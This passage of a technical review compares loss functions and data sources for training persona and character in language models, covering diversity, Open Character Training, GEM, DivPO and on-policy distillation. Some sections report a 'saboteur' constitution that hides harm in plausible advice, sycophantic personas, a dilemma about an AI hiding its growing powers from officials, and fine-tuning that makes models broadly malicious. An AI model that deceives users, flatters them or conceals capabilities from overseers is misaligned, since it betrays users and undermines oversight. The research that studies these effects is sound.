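| Training | Diversity | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
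| SFT | 17.4% | 99.6% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online SFT | 17.1% | 99.5% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

DPO kept slightly more variety than SFT when trained on fixed data, but only half as much when trained online. A model that trains on its own output can enter a loop in which narrower answers produce narrower training data. However, online SFT also trains on its own output, and it kept at least as much variety as ordinary SFT. What seems to reduce variety is the combination of this loop with DPO's loss, which keeps widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers.

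The first row overstates the untrained model's variety, because fewer than half of its 10,000 answers were valid and a smaller set contains fewer repeats. SFT and DPO may therefore have reduced variety less than the scores in the table indicate.

In a second task, the models wrote 16 sets of five keywords for each story title, and the untrained Llama turned each set into a short story. With the untrained Llama's own keywords, the stories for a title contained about 766 different words. That fell to about 704 with the SFT model's keywords and 708 with the DPO model's, so neither objective clearly reduced diversity more.

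None of these models was playing a character. The persona experiments comparing SFT with DPO provide little evidence about variety, though in Li, Liu and colleagues' PAL framework, Llama's replies across the test set were at least as varied after DPO as after SFT.

### Why contrast made early chatbots more varied

In 2020, Cai and colleagues' contrastive loss doubled the share of different words in a dialogue model's replies. They started with a small recurrent network that gave much the same replies to everyone, which may explain why their result seems to contradict everything above. *Better Conversations by Modeling, Filtering, and Optimizing for Coherence and Diversity* (Xu, Dušek and colleagues, 2018) describes how such models favoured the most frequent options in their data. In one example, a speaker confirms that he wants water. The dull reply is "I don't know", and a better one is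 "Well, I got water."

A stock reply like this is both repetitive and incoherent, so removing it improves both diversity and coherence. When Xu and colleagues filtered their film-dialogue training data to keep only replies close in topic to what came before, the share of distinct replies rose from 84% to 89%. A modern model, by contrast, starts with many sensible replies to each message, so training that favours the best of them can reduce diversity.

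Unlike DPO, Cai and colleagues' loss function penalized replies that were given to many different messages. They also measured variety across messages, which a model can increase just by tailoring each reply to the message. Most of the recent drops in diversity appear among repeated answers to one message.

SFT can add variety for a similar reason. Mai and Carson-Berndsen took Mistral 7B Instruct, whose outputs post-training had already narrowed, and fine-tuned it on ordinary dialogue with one reply per conversation. Its answers to the same message became more varied. In this case and in Olmo's, the outcome depended on whether the new data was broader or narrower than the model's existing output.

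### What variety costs in coherence

The simplest remedy is to raise the sampling temperature. Sampling divides every token's score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a value above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely, whether they are original or wrong. Lanchantin and colleagues found that a higher temperature didn't fix the repetitive personas, because quality fell sharply.

Possibility Exploration Fine-Tuning (Mai and Carson-Berndsen, 2024) changes the training instead. GPT-4o wrote four clearly different replies to each of 1,000 conversations. Each reply got a random number from 1 to 9, and the prompt asked for the reply with that number. Training raised the probability of each reply under its own number and used an unlikelihood term to lower it under the other three replies' numbers, so "I'm a doctor" might become more likely under number 4 but less likely under number 8.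 To get five different answers from the trained model, the program prompts it with five different numbers.

They compared it with SFT on the same amount of data. Variety is the average difference in meaning between five replies to a message, and the last column shows how many replies two judges both considered incoherent:

| Training of Mistral 7B | Temperature | Variety | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
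| None | 1.5 | 0.383 | 3.6% |
| SFT, one reply per conversation | 1.0 | 0.495 | 2.6% |
| | 1.25 | 0.535 | 4.5% |
| SFT, four replies per conversation | 0.75 | 0.522 | 3.1% |
| | 1.0 | 0.565 | 4.0% |
| Possibility Exploration | 0.5 | 0.530 | 2.3% |
| | 0.75 | 0.585 | 3.9% |

Raising the temperature of the ordinary SFT model from 1.0 to 1.25 increased variety by 0.04 and nearly doubled the number of incoherent replies. Possibility Exploration reached about the same variety with half as many incoherent replies. Much of the gain came from training on several replies to each conversation, which needs no special loss. Llama 2 followed the same pattern but was less coherent throughout, and 6.3% of its replies were incoherent in its most varied setting.

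Asking the untrained Mistral to list several different replies produced almost as much variety (0.58), but 7.9% of the replies were incoherent and this method took 3.7 times as long.

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps the DPO loss but changes how the developer picks the pairs. The model writes many replies to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO would choose the best reply and reject the worst. DivPO chooses the most unusual reply from a group near the top and rejects the most ordinary one from a group near the bottom. A threshold sets how wide the groups are. "Unusual" can mean that the model gave the reply a low probability, that its words are rare among the other replies, or that another language model rates it the most different.

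In the online persona task, DivPO raised diversity from DPO's 8.5% to 54.1% without making the answers less valid. For story keywords, the threshold that Lanchantin and colleagues highlight gave 74.6% more variety than DPO and lowered the reward model's score by 6.4%. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model used only 31 different words across 16 answers, and "witness" appeared 11 times, while the DivPO model used 58 different words. In the full stories, the widest threshold raised the number of different words from DPO's 708 to 921 and lowered the score by about 7%. Lanchantin and colleagues didn't count incoherent replies, so the reward model's scores are only an indirect measure of coherence.

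For SFT, Li, Chen and colleagues proposed a loss named GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization). In its simplest form, each update takes probability only from the model's most probable token instead of from every other token, and updates stop once the target token is the most probable. They used a gentler version that flattens the distribution. At its optimum, a reply's probability is proportional to its share of the data raised to the power of 0.7. If two replies make up 90% and 10% of the data, GEM aims for about 82% and 18%.

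Llama 3.1 8B had an entropy of 0.76 after training with GEM, compared with 0.42 after ordinary SFT. A judge preferred the two models' answers to GPT-4's at nearly the same rate, 24.9% for GEM and 24.5% for SFT. GEM's lead grew to 3.1 points when a reward model picked the best of 32 answers to each question, since more varied answers include more good ones. Scores on six general tests fell by an average of 0.3 points with GEM, compared with 1.5 with SFT.

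Klypa and Cherednichenko compared GEM with other replacements for the SFT loss. One is focal loss, which multiplies each token's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the token's current probability. With γ at 2, a token that the model already predicts with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01, and one at 0.2 gets 0.64. Rare patterns in the data therefore count for more. Their own loss, TOFU (tempered focal), combines this with GEM. A fourth, λ-PR, also reweights tokens but favours diversity much more strongly. These are averages over the six models on short prompts:

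| Loss | Overlap between answers | Quality (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16 | 3.57 |
| Ordinary SFT | 44 | 4.13 |
| Focal loss | 28 | 4.03 |
| GEM | 26 | 3.98 |
| TOFU | 21 | 3.95 |
| λ-PR | 3 | 2.23 |

The judge rated quality on coherence, consistency and fluency. TOFU undid most of the increase in overlap and lowered quality by less than 0.2 points. A diversity score means little by itself, as λ-PR's results show. Its answers had almost nothing in common with each other but were much worse than the untrained models' answers.

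### Remedies and fixed personas

Two of these methods have been tested on generating personas, but not on maintaining one. When Mai and Carson-Berndsen had their chatbots play random people, the average entropy of the people's age, gender, location, education and occupation was 1.5 bits for the original Mistral, 1.8 after SFT with one reply per conversation, 2.1 with four, and 2.5 with Possibility Exploration. Lanchantin and colleagues' model wrote descriptions of people. Both tests reward a model for producing a different person each time, which is the opposite of what a trained character needs. GEM, focal loss and TOFU have been tried on general instructions, stories, mathematics and code, but not on personas.

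The mathematics of GEM suggests that it could amplify mistakes in the training data. If 5% of the training replies contradict the profile, raising the shares to the power of 0.7 increases the model's target for contradictions to about 11%. The loss increases the share of rare replies whether they are good or bad, so a developer would need to filter the data more strictly than for ordinary SFT.

DivPO could have a similar problem when choosing pairs. "I'm afraid of horses" is an unusual reply for the horse-loving chatbot, but a reward model that scores only general quality might rate it highly, and DivPO would then choose it. The reward would have to include agreement with the profile, so that DivPO chooses the least predictable of the in-character replies. Focal loss might even help a persona directly, since the few words that express it are often ones to which the model assigns low probability.

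## Why do recipes for assistant character use both objectives?

The best-documented public recipe for training an assistant's default character is Maiya and colleagues' Open Character Training. It applies DPO to answers to user messages, then SFT to text in which the model describes itself or talks to a copy of itself. Models kept their character better after both stages than after DPO alone. But the stages differ in their training text as well as their loss, so the experiments don't show that a character needs both losses.

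The combination came from trying things out. In *Opening the black box of character training*, Lambert (2025) says that each stage worked well, and he expects that any standard post-training method could instil a character with enough data. He considers it easy to give a model a personality but hard to produce data that matches what the developer intended.

### A constitution and two kinds of training text

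Each persona begins with a constitution, a hand-written list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous assistant's list includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter", as long as the teasing stays respectful. Eight of the eleven constitutions mainly describe a manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three are about values and describe a loving assistant, a "flourishing" one that puts humanity's interests first, and a saboteur that hides harm in advice that looks helpful.

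The wording of a constitution can affect how the trained model behaves. Dhoot and colleagues found that all four of their models became more risk-averse when the constitution used statements like "I am risk-averse" than when it gave procedures for handling particular situations. Maiya and colleagues refined their constitutions after testing early models.

For the DPO stage, the teacher is GLM 4.5 Air, a larger open model. Its prompt contains the constitution and instructions to live by the traits without mentioning them, and its replies become the chosen ones. The student answers the same messages without the constitution, and its replies become the rejected ones. The students are Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, all already post-trained. Some of the messages come from a general instruction dataset. The rest are written to bring out particular traits, so the models need far fewer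 examples.

The loss in this stage has three parts:

loss = DPO loss + 0.1 × SFT loss on the chosen reply + KL penalty

The KL penalty keeps training stable. Maiya and colleagues added the SFT term to improve generalization, and it also counters likelihood displacement. The stage therefore combines contrastive learning with SFT. In the earlier three-reply example, which used the same β and SFT weight, the SFT term supplied more than half of the initial push towards the in-persona reply. With real replies, the balance depends on whether the code sums or averages the SFT loss over tokens.

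The DPO-trained model then writes the training text for the SFT stage, with the constitution in its prompt. It responds to ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each, including requests for a letter to an earlier version of itself and a Wikipedia-style biography. The nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight principles it lived by. The model also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. In half, it can talk about anything, and in the other half, the prompt invites it to reflect on itself.

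That makes 12,000 transcripts. Before training on them, Maiya and colleagues removed the constitution, so the SFT stage is a form of prompt distillation in which the model learns from its own text. The conversations were much more varied than the answers about itself, and including them made the trained model's writing less repetitive. (In one, two sarcastic copies discussed the process of watching paint dry in great detail.)

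### What SFT adds after DPO

Maiya and colleagues tested whether a trained model would respond in character after an out-of-character answer. The original model answered a user's first message as a plain assistant, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more." The out-of-character answer in its context made another more likely, as with exposure bias.

A classifier then predicted which of the eleven personas had written the follow-up. Its F1 score for the sarcastic persona, for example, combines the share of replies labelled sarcastic that came from the sarcastic model with the share of the sarcastic model's replies that were labelled sarcastic. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would give about 0.09. In a separate test, an LLM judge chose the more coherent reply from each pair, taking into account the model's intended traits.

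| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up F1 after DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Follow-up F1 after DPO and SFT | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Full recipe beats DPO only on coherence | 77% | 75% | 88% |
| Full recipe beats prompting on coherence | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| Full recipe beats activation steering on coherence | 78% | 94% | 82% |

The SFT stage improved the follow-up score on all three models. The full recipe also did better on average than DPO alone when users told the model to drop its role-play. The follow-ups likely improved in part because the SFT conversations have ten turns, while every DPO example has only one. Training on longer conversations might have helped under any loss.

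The coherence results need more caution. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the chosen replies for DPO, and a bias toward its own style could help a trained model beat a prompted one. That bias is less likely to explain why the full recipe beat DPO alone, since the DPO-only model had learned more directly from GLM's text. The percentages also leave out every pair on which the judge's verdict changed when the order of the replies was reversed. If the judge was consistent on 60 of 100 pairs, a 77% win rate would mean only about 46 clear wins in 100.

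Some samples show what the judge may have noticed. When a user asked the sarcastic Llama what it liked to talk about with humans, the DPO-only version made unconnected jokes about cats and technology. The fully trained version answered the question by making fun of the idea that a language model has favourite topics. When asked for a haiku, the original Llama nearly always wrote about winter, twilight or moonlight. The humorous version still wrote about snowflakes after DPO, but after SFT it wrote "My thoughts are popcorn".

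An outside test suggests that a model acquires most of a trait during DPO. *Side Effects of Character Training*, a 2026 workshop paper, scored Qwen at several points in its training on the loving constitution. Much of the gain came during DPO, and some checkpoints from partway through that stage scored at least as high as the one at its end. The final model, after SFT, scored highest.

The scores came from EigenBench, a method in which several models judge one another's answers against a constitution. *EigenBench* (2025) had already tested the loving Llama alongside an ordinary Llama with the constitution in its prompt, and concluded that the training had succeeded.

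### From chat to email

A test from May 2026 checked whether the characters persist in work that doesn't look like chat. It used the three released sets of models and every persona except the saboteur. Each model received a long prompt describing its tools and a task from a user. It then called tools and received simulated results until it sent an email. The persona classifier classified the body of that email.

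| | F1 on emails | F1 on chat replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | about 0.09 | – |
| After DPO | 0.18–0.26 | – |
| After DPO and SFT | 0.29–0.55 | 0.86–0.94 |

The ranges cover the three models. SFT again improved on DPO alone, but even the fully trained models scored at least 30 points lower in email than in chat. The drop varied widely by persona.

The classifier may account for part of the drop, since it was trained on chat replies and not on emails. A follow-up experiment removed the tools and asked the models only to draft the email. Most of the drop disappeared, so the classifier can recognise these personas in an email, and the agent setting itself seems to weaken them. But no human readers checked the emails. Those that agents send may also be shorter or more businesslike than drafts, which would give the classifier less evidence of the persona.

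A weaker persona in an email is sometimes fine. Someone who asks a poetic assistant to reschedule a meeting probably doesn't want the email to rhyme, especially if they're sending it under their own name. It would be more serious if a model's values weakened too. This test can't show whether they do, because its classifier mostly detects writing style.

### The loss or the data?

The SFT stage changes almost everything about the training at once:

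| | DPO stage | SFT stage |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | DPO, an SFT term and a KL penalty | SFT |
| Who writes the wanted text | GLM 4.5 Air | the model being trained |
| What the text is | answers to users | self-descriptions and conversations with a copy |
| Turns per example | 1 | 1 or 10 |
| Average amount of text | 6 million tokens | 8 million tokens |

Any of these differences, or just the amount of extra training, could explain why the full recipe beats DPO alone. A developer could test whether the contrastive loss helps by replacing DPO with SFT on GLM's replies and keeping the second stage the same. If the resulting model did just as well, the rejected replies would be unnecessary. Maiya and colleagues did not train a model with SFT alone. They suspect that the self-descriptions teach details of the character that the constitution leaves out, and suggest varying the amount, diversity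 and source of this text to test this.

The DPO pairs may teach a general style along with the character, since each contrasts the teacher's reply with the student's own. Pairs of this kind worsened results in the safety experiments of *More is Less*.

*Open Character Training: Does model size matter?*, a blogger's replication, shows how strong the style signal can be. It trained a reward model on such pairs for the sycophantic persona, then used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B to score highly on it. The model's replies became short and repetitive, often starting with "A bold", and their entropy fell from 3.55 to 2.03. With a stronger KL penalty and no SFT beforehand, both the repetition and the sycophancy disappeared. The blogger concluded that the reward model had learned to recognise the teacher's style instead of the character. DPO learns from the same contrast, but in this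 replication DPO followed by SFT did produce a sycophant.

*Persona Cartography* tried a simple remedy in a version of the recipe that trains high or low levels of the Big Five traits. The teacher wrote both replies in each pair, and the loss stayed the same. This worked better than using the student's replies as the rejected ones, and it changed the intended trait with less effect on the others.

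The best order for the stages is also uncertain. bledden's replication put SFT first and DPO last, and it also worked. Over 47 training runs with five characters, a score for staying true to the character rose from 0.57 to 0.79, and the share of hostile prompts that broke the character fell from 65% to 35%. Scores for reasoning and authenticity fell by 0.05 and 0.06. The replication used its own characters, data and tests and didn't try the original order, so it can't show which order is better.

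In *The Foundry*, a personal project to train models to speak like a historical figure, adding SFT at the end wiped out the character in several attempts with different settings. The project had first trained Gemma 3 27B with ORPO, which combines SFT and a preference comparison in a single loss. The project's explanation is that ORPO stored the preferences in the same weights as general language ability. Another possible cause is the text used for SFT. In Open Character Training, the model writes that text itself while already in character, so SFT is less likely to pull it away from what it learned through DPO.

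*A list of research directions in character training* proposes replacing the DPO stage with on-policy distillation. It also asks whether the self-descriptions or the conversations matter more in the SFT stage.

### Changes in preferences and abilities

Maiya and colleagues test revealed preferences by giving the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", from a list of about 150 and instructing it to choose one and act on it without revealing which. The model then answers an ordinary user's message, and a judge works out which trait the model chose.

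After 25,000 such choices, each trait has an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. A trait rated 400 points above another should be chosen over it ten times out of eleven. The ratings show how training changed the whole character. For example, training on the flourishing constitution made Llama put more emphasis on ethics and made it less sycophantic than training on the loving constitution, which made it gentler and more contemplative.

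Before training, the three models ranked the traits differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving constitution, the correlation was 0.87, and each model's likes and dislikes were stronger. Traits opposed to the constitution, such as arrogance, also lost points, although the constitutions describe only wanted behaviour. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the constitution. Some traits had to fall, because every choice that one trait wins is a loss for another, but which traits fell is still informative.

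The effects on general ability were mixed. Maiya and colleagues gave the three value-related personas five standard tests. TruthfulQA asks questions that many people answer with a common misconception, WinoGrande tests common sense, and MMLU covers academic subjects:

| Model and test | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
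| Llama, MMLU | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen, WinoGrande | 59.5 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |

The saboteur's losses are probably deliberate, since its constitution calls for advice that sounds plausible but misleads, and its training data therefore contained many subtly wrong answers. Qwen also lost about seven points on TruthfulQA with both benign personas, roughly four times the margin of error, although Maiya and colleagues report no notable changes beyond the saboteur's. It also gained more than ten points on WinoGrande, which is just as hard to explain because nothing in the training teaches common sense. Both changes may have more to do with how the model handles multiple-choice questions than with what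 it knows. The tests didn't cover programming, creative writing or work as an agent.

### Side effects on other values

Training one trait can change others that a developer would want to leave alone. *Side Effects of Character Training* scored versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, each trained on one of the eleven constitutions, against all eleven. The models answered moral dilemmas, such as whether an AI system should hide its growing powers from city officials to prevent accidents. They and three leading models from 2024 and 2025 then judged one another's answers. The scoring gave more weight to judges whose own answers fitted the constitution.

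On average, training on a constitution raised the score for that constitution by 156 points. The scale is logarithmic like Elo, so a gain of that size multiplies the original model's underlying score by about 2.5. The gain was largest for sycophancy (241) and smallest for goodness (15), which is another name for the flourishing constitution. Qwen's earlier post-training had probably left little room for improvement in goodness. Training on any of the other ten constitutions, even the loving one, lowered the goodness score.

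Most worryingly, the sarcastic model gained 140 points on the saboteur's constitution, more than the 115 that the saboteur model gained. A copy of Qwen that was only prompted with the sarcastic constitution did not show this effect.

However, judges may have taken some of the sarcasm literally. In the dilemma about the city officials, the sarcastic model began "Oh yes!" and then mocked the idea of becoming an "autonomous traffic dictator". That is an argument against hiding the powers, but the tone is contemptuous, and the saboteur's constitution includes enjoying people's discomfort. The paper also acknowledges that its method assumes models with a trait are good judges of it, which is doubtful for sabotage.

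A smaller experiment took models trained on the loving, sarcastic or saboteur constitution and prompted each model with each of the three constitutions. On the loving scale, training accounted for 95% of the variation attributed to training or prompts. On the saboteur scale it accounted for only 43%, and a loving prompt reversed most of the effect of saboteur training. This is reassuring for safety, since the good character was harder to dislodge than the bad one. But the original Qwen was already trained to be helpful and harmless, so the loving constitution reinforced that earlier training.

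These results don't show which stage causes the side effects. In the paper's main text, the models are the released ones, which went through both stages, but in its appendix they are checkpoints from the end of DPO. The paper followed only one persona, the loving one, through training, and there DPO had already lowered the goodness score.

The recipe can also change a model when the constitution specifies no change. *Persona Cartography* trained a control version of Llama 3.1 8B with a constitution that specified no variation on any of the Big Five traits. The test measured how often the model apologised after a user wrongly said it had made a mistake. The control training changed this rate almost as much as training for high agreeableness did. Researchers who compare a trained persona only with the original model could therefore mistake an effect of the recipe for an effect of the persona.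 Training methods other than DPO and SFT can have side effects too. Dhoot and colleagues used on-policy distillation, and all four of their risk-averse models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

As a side effect, persona training may protect a model against later harmful fine-tuning. *Context Awareness* fine-tuned the released personas on harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, which can make a model broadly malicious. All eleven Qwen personas, even the poetic and mathematical ones, gave fewer seriously misaligned answers afterwards than a Qwen model that got the same harmful training but had no persona. Most of the Llama personas were protected too, but the sarcastic one became far worse than the Llama model with no persona. The study had no control that first received the same amount of neutral fine-tuning, so the protection might come from extra training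 of any kind.

### Larger models

The blogger also tried the recipe on a larger model, training the sycophantic persona into both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B and repeating the revealed-preference test on each. The rank correlation between a model's preferences before and after training was 0.42 for the small model and 0.70 for the large one, so the large one's preferences changed less. The samples also suggest this. When a user claimed that the Earth was flat, the small model agreed, while the large one praised the user's curiosity but said that the Earth was round.

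This is weak evidence that model size has an effect. It covers only one persona, and each of the 144 traits came up only about 28 times in 2,000 choices, compared with more than 300 times in the original test. The two models also come from different releases.

*Persona Cartography* tested its version of the recipe on models with up to 32 billion parameters and reports that it worked on all of them. The most detailed results are for Llama 3.1 8B, where a developer could multiply the weight changes for a trait to strengthen it, reverse their sign to suppress it, or add the changes for two traits together. In 15-turn conversations, a prompt asking for less openness gradually lost its effect, while the effect of the trained change held steady. The researchers skipped some of the tests in which judges rate a model's own writing for the larger models, so the evidence for those models relies more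 on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire.

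## Does it matter more who writes the training text than which loss is used?

In several recent experiments on small models, changing the training text affected the persona more than changing the loss did. The newest methods have the model write much of that text itself. But a model learning from its own text still needs feedback on which parts are in character, and the kind of feedback matters too.

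### How on-policy distillation works

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the replies and the teacher, a model with the persona description in its prompt, only scores them. One training step goes like this:

1. The student receives a user's message without the persona description and writes a reply.
2. The teacher reads the message, the description and the student's reply, and computes how likely it would have been to write each token.
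3. A program takes the logarithm of the teacher's probability for each token and subtracts the logarithm of the student's.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. The student then writes new replies with its updated weights.

Suppose the student says "I love dogs", and the description given to the teacher says that the character loves horses:

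| | "I" | "love" | "dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Difference of logarithms | 0 | +0.69 | −2.71 |

Training makes "love" more likely and "dogs" much less likely. SFT would raise the probability of every token in a reply the teacher wrote, so the student would never be trained on its own mistake. DPO could use "I love dogs" as a rejected reply, but it would give all three words the same weight.

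The average of these differences over the student's own text, with the sign reversed, is the reverse KL, KL(student ‖ teacher). A program can also compare the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, so the student learns directly that "horses" fits better even though it wrote "dogs". Both methods require the two models to divide text into the same tokens. The simplest way to ensure this is self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student with the description in its prompt.

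The main argument for training a model on its own conversations is that it can practise recovering from mistakes. Suppose a character has a 1% chance of slipping on each turn. If it never recovers after a slip, it will be out of character for an average of about 0.5 turns in a 10-turn conversation and about 15 turns in a 60-turn one. If it recovers immediately, the averages are 0.1 and 0.6 turns.

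AI developers have quickly adopted on-policy distillation for purposes other than training a persona. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a version in which a developer trains a separate specialist for each field and distils them all into one student. This version first appeared in MiMo Flash v2 in January 2026, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten teachers. Some labs still combine their specialists in other ways. The survey names technical fields such as mathematics and coding, so this adoption doesn't show that the method suits a persona.

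### Rewards from a judge

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own text, but a judge usually scores each reply as a whole. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* applied it to models that play a therapy patient, a student or a chat partner. Developers use such simulated people to train and test other AI systems, so the characters need to stay consistent. But a model playing a depressed patient may become cheerful after one turn, partly because ordinary post-training favours a cheerful, helpful manner.

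The paper defines three measures of consistency, all scored by an LLM judge. For the first, the judge compares each reply with the persona description. For the second, it compares each reply with the speaker's earlier lines and gives no credit to a reply that conflicts with any of them. If a patient speaks ten times and only the last line contradicts an earlier one, the score is 8/9, because the first line has no earlier lines to contradict. For the third, the judge checks whether the conversation still supports the right answers to questions about the persona. This can catch a patient with social anxiety who gradually becomes keen on large parties.

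Any of these scores can serve as the reward for each reply. Training this way reduced inconsistency by over 55% and worked better than SFT or prompting. The researchers checked the measures against human ratings, but an LLM judge supplied both the reward and the final score, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write replies that the judge scores highly.

Small errors in a judge's scores can also have large effects, because GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reply's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four equally good replies get 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the last one's advantage is 1.73, the same as if the scores had been 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0.

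Comparative policy optimization (CPO) tries to reduce this noise by having the judge score all the replies to a message relative to one another. According to *CPO*, this raised the judge's agreement with people by up to 20%. The trained models improved much less, scoring 0.04 to 0.08 points higher on CharacterBench's five-point scale than models trained with GRPO. CPO also beat SFT and GRPO in whole simulated conversations, but that test used the same character profiles as the training.

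### A teacher with a longer profile

*OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied on-policy self-distillation to role-play, with Qwen 2.5 7B as both student and teacher. The teacher was given a character profile of about 2,000 tokens, while the student ended up with about 100, enough for a name, a role and a few traits. Sherlock Holmes's long profile includes his monograph on tobacco ash and his clipped way of explaining deductions. The short one contains little beyond a description of him as a brilliant, arrogant detective who lives on Baker Street and works with Watson.

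Before any training, a GPT-5.1 judge scored the model 76.2 out of 100 with the long profile and 58.1 without it. The profile raised the score for the character's identity by only 5 points, but raised the score for the character's knowledge by 29.

During training, another Qwen model plays the user, and 30% of its turns probe something in the long profile. At first, the student sees a 500-token summary of the whole profile and talks for 20 turns. Later, it sees only the character's identity and personality and talks for 40. The teacher changes more slowly than the student because each update keeps 99.5% of its weights and mixes in 0.5% of the student's. GPT-5.1 filters out conversations that go badly out of character, since the teacher's scores may be unreliable after such text.

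The loss switches between the two directions of KL divergence according to the teacher's entropy, H, at each token:

g = σ( (H − average H) / τ )

loss = (1 − g) · KL(student ‖ teacher) + g · KL(teacher ‖ student)

Suppose the average entropy is 1.2 and τ is 1. At a token where the teacher is confident, with an entropy of 0.3, g is 0.29, so reverse KL gets 71% of the weight and pushes the student towards the word the character would use. At a token where many words would do, with an entropy of 2.1, forward KL gets 71% of the weight and helps the student keep its range of wording. Xu and colleagues labelled 100 low-entropy tokens by hand and found that 72 were terms from the character's special knowledge. Most of the high-entropy tokens were fillers and similar words.

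Finally, OSPD adds an ordinary SFT loss on character dialogues, so only part of its training text comes from the student. Without this loss, replies became repetitive and sometimes broke off, and a fluency score fell from 92 to 72 out of 100.

### OSPD against SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues trained the same 7B model in seven ways and tested every version with the short profile. The fourth column shows how many points out of 100 a persona-consistency score lost as conversations grew from 10 to 60 turns:

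| Training | CharacterBench (out of 5) | CharacterEval, persona (out of 5) | Lost by 60 turns | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.00 | 2.90 | 22.0 | 4.2 hours |
| SFT, then DPO | 3.15 | 3.08 | – | 7.8 hours |
| PCL | 3.19 | 3.06 | – | – |
| Off-policy distillation from a 72B teacher | 3.27 | 3.16 | 16.5 | 12.8 hours |
| CPO | 3.28 | 3.33 | – | – |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | 3.39 | 3.47 | 12.0 | 38.5 hours |
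| OSPD | 3.51 | 3.49 | 5.2 | 18.6 hours |

The methods differ most in long conversations. SFT's consistency fell from 82.0 to 60.0, while OSPD's fell only from 88.2 to 83.0. In one example, a user asks Holmes about his mornings on turn 32. The SFT model says, "I usually wake up early and have breakfast." The OSPD model answers that "Routine is the enemy of the observant mind." (Beyond 60 turns, OSPD also got worse quickly.)

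Testing with the short profile favours OSPD, which trains the model for that situation. With the long profile in the prompt, SFT scored 4.23 on CharacterBench, multi-turn reinforcement learning 4.35 and OSPD 4.08. The untrained model scored 3.81 with the long profile, higher than OSPD's 3.51 with the short one. A developer who has a detailed profile and room for it in the prompt should probably try prompting with it first, and SFT would then be an easy way to improve the result.

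Xu and colleagues argue that OSPD moves the missing knowledge into the model's weights. That can't fully explain the CharacterBench results, because they tested only characters that the model hadn't trained on. The model may have become better at using what it learned about famous characters in pre-training, or at inventing details that fit a short description. Invention is risky when a character has an established history. The OSPD version of Holmes sometimes made up a detailed but wrong explanation when asked about a chemical reaction that wasn't in his profile.

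Removing one part of OSPD at a time gives a more direct comparison of text and loss:

| Version | CharacterBench |
|---|---|
| Full OSPD | 3.51 |
| Without the filter | 3.47 |
| Without the gradual shortening of the profile | 3.41 |
| Reverse KL only | 3.38 |
| Without the SFT loss | 3.38 |
| Forward KL only | 3.37 |
| Conversations from another source | 3.29 |

Replacing the student's own conversations did the most harm, lowering the score by 0.22, compared with 0.13 or 0.14 for using only one direction of KL. The resulting score of 3.29 is almost the same as that for distillation from the 72B model, so a teacher ten times as large didn't make up for the different text. But training a model on its own text doesn't guarantee a good persona model. CPO trains on the model's own replies, but it scored only 0.01 points higher than off-policy distillation on CharacterBench. Its lead on CharacterEval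 was larger.

All these differences are uncertain because Xu and colleagues ran each main method once. They also reran PCL, CPO and multi-turn reinforcement learning, and may not have found the best settings for them. LLM judges scored CharacterBench and CharacterEval. The CharacterEval judge, GPT-5.1, had also filtered the training conversations. This overlap probably explains only a little of the gain, since removing the filter lowered the CharacterEval score by just 0.09.

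Two further tests support the ranking. The methods ranked in the same order on Llama 3 8B, where SFT scored 2.91, off-policy distillation 3.17, reinforcement learning 3.28 and OSPD 3.40. Human annotators preferred OSPD to SFT in 63% of comparisons and SFT in 19%. They preferred OSPD to reinforcement learning in 43% and reinforcement learning in 28%. The annotators compared conversations of only five turns, so they haven't confirmed OSPD's main advantage, which is in long conversations.

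### One loss, many texts

An experiment on mathematics shows how much the text can matter when the loss stays the same. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems and then measured how well it could stay in an assigned persona. Some versions had a random persona in the prompt during training, such as a type of expert or worker, and none of these personas appeared in the mathematics tests. An LLM judge scored consistency out of 5 on PersonaGym, a role-play benchmark:

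| Training | Solutions used | Persona in prompt | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.19 |
| SFT | the dataset's | no | 2.53 |
| SFT | the dataset's | yes | 2.88 |
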